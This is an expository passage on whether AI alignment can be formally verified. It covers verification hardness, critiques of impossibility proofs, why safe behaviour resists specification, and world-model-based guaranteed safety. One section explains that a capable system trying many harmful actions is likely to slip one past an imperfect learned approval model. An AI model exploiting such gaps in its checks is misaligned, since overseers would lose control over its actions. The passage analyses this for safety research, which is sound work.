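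Researchers show this by encoding a known hard problem, 3-SAT, in a network. The task in 3-SAT is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such neuron per clause, and their sum is the number of failed clauses. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the network computes a second sum, of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, which is zero only when every x is 0 or 1. Some input makes both sums zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

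VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables, because their makers know the right answers and can use them to catch faulty verifiers. The networks' inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so restricting inputs to a bounded box doesn't make the problem easy.

The theorem assumes that the verifier must give a definite answer for every network and that networks can grow without limit, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. ACAS Xu's networks have 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2^300 patterns of on and off. Some of its properties originally took days to check, and the checks for others never finished. The organisers now allow less than two minutes for each property. Still, nobody can promise in advance that the next network will avoid the worst case.

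### Rice's theorem

A stronger result applies to programs in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all behaviours have the property or none do. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies this theorem to alignment. He points out that it covers what a program computes, not features of its text such as length. Since alignment concerns what a system does, he concludes that no universal verifier of alignment can exist.

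That conclusion is correct, but like Pérez-Acle's result about gatekeepers, it concerns an algorithm that must judge every program. Rice's theorem also applies to C programs, yet people proved seL4 correct. The theorem doesn't cover networks like those in the competition, which always finish after a fixed number of steps, so a solver with enough time will reach an answer.

Language models are more complicated because they feed their own output back in as input. Theorists have shown that idealised transformers with unlimited precision, or with as much room for intermediate reasoning as they need, can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can. A real model has a maximum text length and finite memory, so Rice's theorem no longer applies, and a checker could in principle go through every case. But with 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there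 are about 10^4699 possible inputs, far too many to check.

According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding undecidability by building only finite systems that are sure to halt. He replies with a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures. Restricting verification to finite machines therefore doesn't make a universal verifier possible. But he concedes that one fixed finite machine can still be checked, however long that may take, which is all the builder of a particular system needs.

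### A trilemma for alignment certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, makes the most ambitious claim of this kind, and grants for the sake of argument that someone has defined alignment exactly, as a score from 0 to 1. The claim is that no verification procedure can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it certifies only systems whose score reaches a set threshold.
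- Generality: it certifies every system that reaches the threshold, and its certificate covers every possible input, without any bound.
- Tractability: its running time is polynomial in the size of the system, so that it grows like a fixed power of the size and doesn't, say, double with each added neuron.

Any two, according to Agarwal, are possible together. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and its parts vary in strength.

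In the trilemma, generality requires both that the certificate cover all inputs and that the verifier be complete, meaning that it never rejects an aligned system. Without completeness the trilemma would be false, since a procedure that rejects everything is sound, fast and valid for all inputs. That procedure is useless, but some procedures are useful even though they sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Examples are interval bound propagation and a gatekeeper that refuses any program without a proof. A developer who wants a certificate for one system can accept a verifier that rejects some other safe systems.

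Bounding the inputs doesn't by itself make sound verification tractable. The 3-SAT networks show that the problem stays hard on a bounded box as the networks grow. Agarwal also says that a verifier can be both sound and tractable if it covers only a bounded set of inputs, and gives the example of Reluplex, which takes polynomial time "for fixed-size networks". But polynomial time describes how running time grows with size, so it means little for networks of a fixed size. Verification becomes fast when the verifier is allowed to answer "don't know".

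In one of the paper's three arguments, Agarwal assumes that any fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, while alignment depends on all of them. That limit applies to a tester who runs the system and watches the output, but not to a verifier that reads the weights. For example, the interval calculation earlier in this section covered infinitely many pairs of inputs with six additions and subtractions.

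Another argument starts from the fact that two networks can compute the same function with different internal workings. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Agarwal assumes that two such networks can differ in how aligned they are, and concludes that no test of behaviour can determine whether a network is aligned. This appears to conflict with another assumption in the paper, which Rice's theorem requires, that alignment depends only on what the system computes. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they will also behave identically in situations that no tester foresaw. Their internal differences could matter if someone later retrained or edited them, but that concerns their behaviour after the change.

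A weaker version of the point still holds. Two networks can agree on every test anyone has run and still differ on other inputs, perhaps because one learned the intended goal and the other learned something that merely coincided with it during training. Agarwal accepts that it remains possible to give guarantees over bounded inputs and guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

### When a system changes itself

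Gumbau Mezquita argues that certificates fail for another reason once a system can rewrite itself. Rice's theorem implies that even if someone has proved the current version safe, no algorithm can decide for every possible self-modification whether the next version will also be safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep an automatic guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general.

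The theorem supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Engineers could build a system that never changes its proof checker and installs an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version meets the specification. Its behaviour would keep changing, and there would be a proof for every version. However, it would reject some safe updates because nobody could find a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, and says the restriction sacrifices generality. He defines a system as general only if it can modify itself without such limits, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone needs that kind of generality, which the theorem doesn't show.

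In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. He claims, among other results, that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. He assumes that the system can represent any pattern of yes and no answers on a large set of inputs, and that safety must hold for every input. A result of that kind is plausible under these assumptions and close to what Katz and colleagues had already shown, but it describes only the hardest cases. Yao concludes from it and his other arguments that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. This is hard to reconcile with ACAS Xu, whose networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and whose properties people have been checking since 2017.

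He also argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, and that making it safe would require examples covering all of those rules. Some rules are hard to state, but others, such as the payment rule, cover infinitely many cases in one line and need no examples. Yao wrote in June 2025 that a Lean proof of the core theorems was in progress. A finished proof would show that the theorems follow from his assumptions, but readers have most reason to question the assumptions themselves.

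### Networks designed for proof

All of these results concern verifiers that must handle any network or program they receive, but designers can choose to build one that is easier to verify. The simplest example is a limit on the output. If the last step of a network replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 100 with 100, a one-line proof shows that the output lies between 0 and 100 for every input and every possible setting of the weights.

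Some architectures make more interesting properties easy to check. VNN-COMP includes two-level lattice networks, which take minimums and maximums of many linear functions. Specialised algorithms verify them quickly, although the competition's examples have only two inputs.

Certified training instead changes how a network learns. During training, the developer computes bounds on the outputs and adjusts the weights both to tighten those bounds and to get the labels right, so verification tends to succeed on the finished network. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier also proved that changing each pixel value by up to two brightness steps would not alter the correct label. A network of the same design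 trained to withstand eight steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and the proved share was 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly but have no such guarantee.

A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove it robust on only 60.3% of images. The verifier timed out after more than 16 minutes per image on 14% of images, compared with 7% for the narrower network. The extra timeouts are enough to account for the whole difference in the share proved robust. The wider network may be as robust as the narrower one, or more so, but its developers cannot tell.

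Designing a network for proof therefore helps avoid the difficulty described by the worst-case theorems, but it sacrifices some accuracy and size. Developers of an aircraft controller with five inputs may readily accept that tradeoff. Large language models are thousands of times larger than any network in VNN-COMP, and the properties their developers would need to prove are much harder to state than a limit on brightness. No result from the competition shows how much capability these models would lose if they were designed for proof.

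## Why is safe behaviour so hard to write down?

Most ordinary software has no formal specification either. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from the software security research contractor Galois, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. It describes a scenario in which aliens will destroy humanity unless people deliver a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. People could probably do it, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler, and the author bets that it would cost less than a run of Marvel films ($2.2–2.4 billion). If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, money alone would not help, because nobody can say exactly what a browser must do.

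This scepticism comes from people who verify software for a living. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024), a talk by a principal scientist at Galois, lists proofs about parsers (programs that read structured data), cryptography and software that controls physical machines. The article suggests that once a good specification exists, verifying the system is expensive but not difficult. This is truer of compilers and kernels than of neural networks, for which even a one-line property such as local robustness can be too hard to prove.

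Galois' clients usually have plenty of informal specifications, which may be a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of prose requirements. When Galois' engineers find that the system violates one, the client often replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. Writing a specification with the client is no easier, because the engineers keep asking about situations the client has never considered. People can build and run a useful system without deciding what it should do in every situation.

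### Several years on PDF

Correct behaviour is hard to specify even for a program that reads PDF files. The PDF Association maintains a standard for the format, but many files break it. For example, a PDF contains a table that records where each part of the document begins, and a faulty program may write the wrong positions. Users are likely to blame a PDF reader that refuses a file, so developers make their readers repair such mistakes. Each reader repairs them slightly differently, so two readers can show different documents from the same file.

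The company Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF as part of SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing file formats. In a large collection of files, they could identify some as well formed and others as attacks, but they could not classify most of them as good or bad. Galois says the finished specification describes neither what existing PDF software does nor what it should do, and that it is unclear how anyone would produce a specification that is widely accepted.

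Galois concludes that outside a few fields there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. The PDF case supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Several years of work failed to produce a specification that was both exact and acceptable to the people who use the format. The PDF Association could get an exact specification by declaring one reader program correct in every detail, but most users would probably reject it because files they open every day would become invalid.

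### Five marks of a useful specification

According to Galois, the most useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about and encapsulated, meaning that a clear boundary separates the system from its surroundings. Designers and users also broadly agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. CompCert's specification has all five properties, but it would be hard to write a specification of "an aligned AI system" that had any of them.

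A mathematically clean specification should use only a few simple mathematical ideas. CompCert's specification refers to programs and their behaviours, which have exact definitions, but a specification of alignment has to refer to intentions, people and harm. Russell's probabilities over preferences are mathematically clean, but they don't define those terms for real people.

AI companies already write specifications of AI behaviour in prose, so researchers have been able to test whether people can reason about them easily. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models OpenAI's full published specification, along with a request and a reply from one of OpenAI's models, and asked each whether the reply complied. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on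 a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The judges were language models, and the researchers had written the requests to set one value against another, so people judging everyday requests might agree more often.

Encapsulating a system requires deciding where its responsibility ends. The compiler CompCert is responsible only for the machine code it outputs. If an AI assistant is responsible only for the text it produces, a program can check rules about that text, but the text may still persuade a reader to sell her house. If the assistant is also responsible for what the reader does next, the specification has to describe the reader as well as the text.

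There is also no broad agreement on how an assistant should behave. In one request from the same study, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs. People can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should write it. Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies, and found substantial differences between most of the models on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. These differences show that the companies have not trained their models to one standard, though they do not prove that people disagree.

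A single company's document can also contradict itself. For 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, the judges found no clearly compliant reply from any of five OpenAI models. The figure was 5.1% in a sample of requests on which those models strongly disagreed. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other, which can leave a model with no compliant reply.

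The last mark is stability. CompCert's requirement that compilation preserve meaning stays the same when its developers add an optimisation. But if a developer lets a chat assistant send email, it can do harm in ways that rules written for chat don't cover. People's ideas of harm also change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the main weakness of value alignment is treating a specification as finished, but does not claim that values cannot be formally represented.

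Galois drew these five marks from past successes as a rule of thumb. A specification without them would probably be of little use, but someone might still write one. According to the article, even compilers fit the marks only because of half a century of work on specification tools, so more systems may fit them later.

### Harm compared with what?

An engineer who wants to prove that a system causes no harm needs a definition of harm. Philosophers have struggled to give one, and some suggest abandoning the notion. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a formal definition that uses a causal model, which is a set of equations for how events affect one another. It also uses a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good the outcome is for the person, and a default utility for comparison. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose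 utility is below the default.

One of their examples is a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Survival has utility 1 and death 0. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would probably have achieved, so their default is 1 and the system did harm. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. If the system would have missed this tumour anyway, the default is 0 and there was no harm. The two sides agree on the facts and the definition of harm, but they reach opposite answers because they choose different defaults.

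Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the definition shows where the disagreement lies. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a second formal definition, which also takes a causal model, a utility function and a default action or policy as inputs. So it is possible to define harm formally, but both definitions need inputs that computer science cannot supply. A hospital could agree on a default with its patients, whereas the developer of a general assistant would need defaults for everything its users might do with it.

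Andrew Dickson develops that last point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation cannot know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Misinformation is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can badly mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so whether it counts as misinformation can depend on where it appears.

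### A bug in someone else's database

A commenter on Dickson's post gave an example that involves no human values at all. Suppose a program must never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger a bug, known or unknown, in a copy of MySQL 5.1.32, a database program, running somewhere on the internet. A programmer can write the requirement down:

For every server s that the program can reach, and every series of requests r that it can send, r triggers no bug in s.

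The sentence is precise in form, but its terms are undefined. A proof checker would need the code of every server on the internet and a definition of a bug for each one, and nobody has either. The program could meet the requirement by never contacting anything, but then it would be useless. A checker can verify a requirement about the program itself from its code alone, such as the commenter's example that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. "Causes no harm anywhere" has the same problem as the database requirement, except that the checker would need descriptions of people, companies and ecosystems instead of servers.

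*Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* explains that a proof can block many ways of subverting a system without anyone having to anticipate them. If the database's specification defines exactly how it answers each request, a proof that the database meets the specification rules out every bug that would make it answer differently. The proof protects only the system whose code it covers, so the database's owner could solve the commenter's problem, but the programmer who sends the requests could not.

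### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to show that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever something outside the specification determines what is harmful. The argument uses information theory. Young writes O for the true verdict on each situation, harmful or not, and I for the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the true verdict is before anyone consults the specification. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit, and if none are, it is 0. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is:

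I(O;I) < H(O)

In words, some uncertainty about harm always remains. Young only sketches a proof, in which O lies outside the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would determine O completely, so no specification is perfect.

The first observation assumes the conclusion. Suppose a bank decides that payments over $100 without approval are harmful and all others are harmless. The bank makes this decision outside the program, but a programmer can copy it exactly into the specification. The specification then classifies every payment correctly, and I(O;I) equals H(O). The strict inequality I(O;I) < H(O) also fails if no situation is harmful, because both sides are then zero. Information theory guarantees only that I(O;I) is never greater than H(O). To show that it is always smaller, Young would need to explain why nobody can copy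 the truth about harm into a specification, and the fact that this truth is external does not explain it. Young grants that critics could challenge the paper's assumptions about external reference.

Young labels three further claims as conjectures. They concern semantic entropy, which measures how widely people's meanings for a word vary. If half of people take "harm" to mean physical injury and half take it to include distress, its semantic entropy is 1 bit. The first conjecture is that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero. Young argues that the entropy of O must then also be above zero, and that I(O;I) must therefore be less than the entropy of O. The last step does not follow, because mutual information can equal entropy even when the entropy is above zero. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information between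 the toss and an accurate record of its result is also 1 bit.

The ambiguity behind the conjecture is real, though. In one of Young's examples, a medical system must "minimise harm" when it can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. A programmer could easily implement this as either "treat the worst injury first" or "reduce the total injury most". The instruction fits both rules, and its author may never have decided between them.

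Even if the theorem were true, it would not count against partial specifications, which don't try to capture all harm. Young proposes to measure safety by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O), and describes systems with a higher ratio as better aligned. Take eight equally likely situations, four of them harmful, and compare three specifications:

| Specification | Harmful situations it permits | Harmless situations it forbids | I(O;I)/H(O) |
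|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Cautious | 0 | 2 | 31% |
| Lenient | 1 | 0 | 55% |

The cautious specification permits no harmful actions, yet it scores lower than the lenient one. The ratio counts forbidding a harmless action and permitting a harmful one as the same kind of error, but a designer who cares about safety would distinguish between them.

An omission from a specification matters only if the system can act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether a gap is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A program that can only choose between three delivery routes needs no rule against blackmail, but an agent with an email account might. This is compatible with Young's recommendation to build systems that work safely with incomplete specifications.

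### Forbidding more than necessary

A designer who cannot describe the harmful actions exactly can forbid a larger set that is easier to describe. The compiler for the programming language Rust does this with its borrow checker, which checks how code uses memory. It rejects any program that it cannot show to be free of certain memory errors, including some safe programs. Programmers accept this inconvenience because they can usually rewrite a rejected program. A list of approved actions restricts an agent in the same way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions.

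Defenders of verification say that this is all they asked for. Another commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. One of the proposal's examples was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require a definition of harm to humans. But the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list. The synthesiser could still make a newly designed virus that is not on it, and new viruses are a large part of what worries people about AI and biology.

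*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that longer lists do not solve this, because the number of unacceptable behaviours to list could be exponentially large. If twenty yes-or-no circumstances each affect whether an action is acceptable, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The paper therefore suggests keeping the specification vague and applying it cautiously. A guardrail would block an action if the probability of a violation exceeded a threshold under at least one plausible reading of the specification.

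Suppose an assistant is told not to harm customers, and the threshold for blocking an action is a 1% chance of harm. A proposed message has a 0.1% chance of costing the customer money and a 4% chance of revealing something private. If "harm" could plausibly include loss of privacy, the guardrail blocks the message, and nobody has to decide what "harm" really means. But each additional reading blocks more actions, and an assistant that respects every reading may be able to do very little. The guardrail also fails if its list omits the reading people meant, or if its probabilities are wrong. The paper describes the result as a lower standard of safety than a complete guarantee.

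Developers can also plan to fill the gaps later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem with business contracts, which routinely fail to cover everything. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more when they renegotiate. A developer could likewise start an AI system with a few rules and add others as problems appear. Any guarantee then lasts only until the next revision, and the plan works only if the system lets people revise it.

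Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction or shutdown. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* reports formal guarantees of it, both for single decisions and for longer sequences, even when the system sees only part of its surroundings. The same post says that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable, and presents corrigibility as one of a narrow group of goals that avoid the main obstacle. Corrigibility is much closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than a spending limit is. The guarantees hold in a mathematical model, though, and the chance of failure depends on how many errors the system makes in learning and planning, which someone would have to measure in a real system. Corrigibility also does not guarantee any particular outcome, since a corrigible system accepts bad corrections along with good ones.

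Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes an approach that needs even less specification. His testing library, Hypothesis, checks individual properties directly against the program, so developers don't have to specify everything the program does. He estimates that about a million developers use it. They don't get a proof, but the first property they write is already useful. Galois sees the same advantage in ordinary test cases.

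### Specifications learned from people

Another way round the problem is to let a program learn from human judgements. For example, people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to predict which they will prefer. Shah favoured such specifications in the comments on his Alignment Newsletter, provided they are "assumed to be good but not perfect".

A trained network is itself a program, so a learned specification already has a form that a computer can use. A verifier could in principle be asked to prove a statement like this:

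For every input x in a given range, score(system(x)) > 0.9.

A scoring network is an easy way to get a computer-readable specification of good behaviour, but it lacks almost all the properties that make a specification useful. Nobody can read it to find out what it requires, and the verifier has to analyse two networks instead of one. Above all, the theorem would show only that the system scores well on that network. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* observes that reward models and preference data shift the alignment problem to the specification.

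The same issue of Shah's newsletter gives an example of such a model going wrong. Sam Devlin, Raluca Georgescu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a program was controlling a character. The classifiers agreed with human judges when comparing a person with a program. When they had to say which of two programs moved more like a person, only one of the six did better than chance, at 52.5%, and the worst agreed with people 22.5% of the time. Shah believed the sample contained only about 40 judgements, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, most of the classifiers failed at a task very similar to the one they had learned.

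Small errors also matter more when a capable system searches for high scores. Suppose a learned model wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand. A system that tries one harmful action at random will almost certainly be refused, but if it tries a thousand different ones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a theoretical study of this danger, treats training on human rankings as giving an AI system only a partial encoding of human values, and warns that the differences between the encoding and the values can lead to undesirable actions.

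Learned specifications therefore suit testing better than proof. A tester who finds a low-scoring action can show it to a person, who decides whether it is actually bad. A proof that every action scores well produces no example for a person to check.

### Specifying the wider system

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on formal verification, argues that a larger system can be easier to specify than one of its parts. In a layered computer system, an application is written in a programming language, a compiler translates it, and a processor executes the result. Engineers need a specification for each boundary between layers, and the definition of a programming language can fill a book even when the application's specification fits on a page. A mistake in any of these specifications could invalidate the guarantee that verification provides.

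Suppose a program asks for the 101st item in a list of 100. The application's proof assumes that the language returns a safe default value. The compiler's proof treats the request as an error after which anything may happen, so the compiler may delete a later safety check. Each proof is correct on its own terms, but the combined system is unsafe. Engineers would find the mismatch if they tried to join the proofs into one theorem about the whole system, because the application's proof needs a guarantee that the compiler's proof doesn't provide. Once the proofs are joined, the specifications in the middle are no longer part of the trusted base, because any mistakes left in them can't invalidate the final theorem. Readers have to check only the specification at the top, which says what the whole system should do, and the one at the bottom, which describes what it runs on.

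The essay's author has helped to do this for an internet-controlled lightbulb, with one proof covering all the digital parts, and for the software of a garage-door opener. The garage door's requirement, that only the holder of a secret key can open or close it, is far simpler than the cryptography inside.

For AI, this would mean specifying a whole factory or payment service and treating the AI system as one of its parts. Nobody would have to specify the AI system's goals if the proof showed that the whole factory or service met its requirement. However, the designer would have to verify everything around the AI system as well. The essay admits that writing the specification for the whole system remains a challenge. That specification is easy to write for a garage door, and the method removes the need for long, error-prone specifications of the parts. Nobody knows how to write one for a general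 assistant. Expanding the scope helps only if the larger system has a simpler purpose than its parts, and a system that includes the assistant's users and their society does not obviously have one.

### Unwritten, unaffordable or impossible

People who say that safe behaviour has no specification may mean that nobody has written one yet, that writing one would cost too much, or that writing one is impossible. For AI alignment as a whole, the evidence clearly supports the first claim. The second applies to many narrower requirements, such as the rules scattered across a client's 7,000 pages, which experts could formalise if someone paid them for long enough. The second claim is harder to apply to alignment, because nobody can estimate the cost of a task without knowing the steps. CompCert gives some idea of what a verified GCC would cost, but nothing comparable exists for a definition of good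 behaviour.

The third claim is true if a specification must agree with everybody's judgement in every case. If one person judges an action harmful and another judges it harmless, no specification can match both judgements. A hospital, a company or a parliament can still choose one answer and write it down, as lawmakers do all the time.

Other arguments do not show that safe behaviour is impossible to specify. The list of unacceptable behaviours is exponentially long, so nobody can name them one at a time, but a short rule such as the payment limit needs no list. Gumbau Mezquita appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He concludes that some AI systems are safe but cannot be proved safe within the rules. His argument starts from a formal statement of safety, so it limits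 what people can prove, not what they can specify.

Even if safe behaviour can be specified, the specification may not arrive in time to help. Galois expects the lack of specifications to become the main obstacle if AI makes proofs easy to produce. Unlike alignment researchers, its engineers had a written standard to start from when they tried to specify PDF. They also had the cooperation of the people who maintain the standard and a vast supply of examples, but after several years they still had no specification that users would accept.

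## Can a world model and a limit on harm make safety formally specifiable?

Engineers could name the effects that people most want to avoid and prove that an AI system is very unlikely to cause them, instead of writing down everything a good system should do. The software engineer David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Stuart Russell, set out the most developed plan of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about the harm it might do.

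Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each action it proposes, and produces a certificate that, if the world model is right, the specification holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone cannot justify this kind of confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions may change, for example, if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

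### Heating a tank of water

Suppose an AI system controls the hot water in a nursing home, where water above 50°C could scald someone. The specification is that the water in the tank never goes above 50°C. The world model has two rules: a minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 2°C, and the temperature does not rise while the heater is off. The water is now at 35°C or below, and the system proposes to heat it for seven minutes. The verifier calculates 35 + 7 × 2 = 49 and approves the plan. It would reject a plan to heat the water for eight minutes, because the water might reach 51°C.

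Without a world model, the verifier could prove claims only about the system's outputs, for example that the system never runs the heater for more than seven minutes. The $100 payment rule is also about outputs. The world model connects outputs to outcomes, which include most of the harms people worry about.

As with the payment monitor, nobody has to understand the AI system, because the verifier checks only its plans. A gatekeeper between the system and the heater lets through only plans with a valid proof.

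In most real settings no model can rule out harm completely, so the guarantee is a limit on its probability. Write M for the world model and δ for the limit:

P(harm, if M is right) ≤ δ

Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the water is certain to stay below 50°C, the system gains nothing by making it safer still, whereas a system meant to make scalds as rare as possible would always have a reason to do more.

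A specification that limits one harm can leave out another. Water at 40°C cannot scald anyone, but Legionella bacteria grow well in it. A plan to keep the tank at 40°C for a month would pass verification, because the specification does not cover bacterial growth.

### How strict each component has to be

The paper grades possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows the lowest level, one middle level and the highest level of each scale.

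| Component | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Level 7: everything people might want, in every context |
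| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: an automated search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Level 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, people know how much of the space of possible situations the search has yet to cover. The paper's looser definition also admits estimates that would become correct with unlimited computing time. Nora Ammann, a co-author, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at a given moment, because the search may have missed some ways harm could happen.

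Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as one that keeps a robot from hitting things. A level 4 specification has a logical structure but relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts such as "injury", so it has the same weaknesses as learned specifications. A level 7 specification would solve the problem that every attempt in the previous section failed to solve. The framework therefore covers both ordinary safety engineering and a complete theory of human values, and evidence that ordinary safety engineering works is not evidence that such a theory can be specified.

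### How much risk a proof leaves

Suppose a verifier proves that a controller causes harm with probability at most 0.001 if its world model is right. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In that case the proof sets no limit on the harm, so the probability could be as high as 1. The total risk is at most:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

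This total is 21 times the figure in the proof. Proving a lower limit would hardly help, since even a limit of one in a million would leave the total at 2.0%. If the engineers instead cut the chance of a bad model to 0.2%, the total would fall to about 0.3%.

The true risk may be far below 2.1%, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If it did so one time in twenty, the total would be about 0.2%. But the one-in-twenty figure would come from the engineers' judgement, as the 2% did, and not from the proof. An adversary makes the worst case more realistic, because someone who wants to cause harm will search for the situation that the model leaves out and may reach it every time.

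Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that acts in steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this is 99.994% for a minute but only about 92% for a day. The paper suggests approving a system for a short time and switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods are also easier to verify.

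### The claim that proof is the only path

Two of the co-authors, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro, had already made bolder claims. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes proof as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It claims that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems as formal systems, and can require an AI system that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wants harm to be impossible "according to the laws of physics", however clever the adversary.

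The "only path" claim depends on what counts as a guarantee. If only a proof counts, the claim is trivially true, but an AI system without a proof might still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. Their claim about social systems is harder to defend. The 2024 paper, which they co-authored, expresses doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand, and says that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

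The appeal to physics also requires a model. The laws of physics limit how fast a heater can warm water, but a proof about a particular tank must include how much water is in it. At level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues do include world models that people have derived from fundamental physics, but they expect the computation required to be a major obstacle.

### Mars landers and self-driving cars

Andrew Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to prove that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely or that a transistor would not break. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk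 to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

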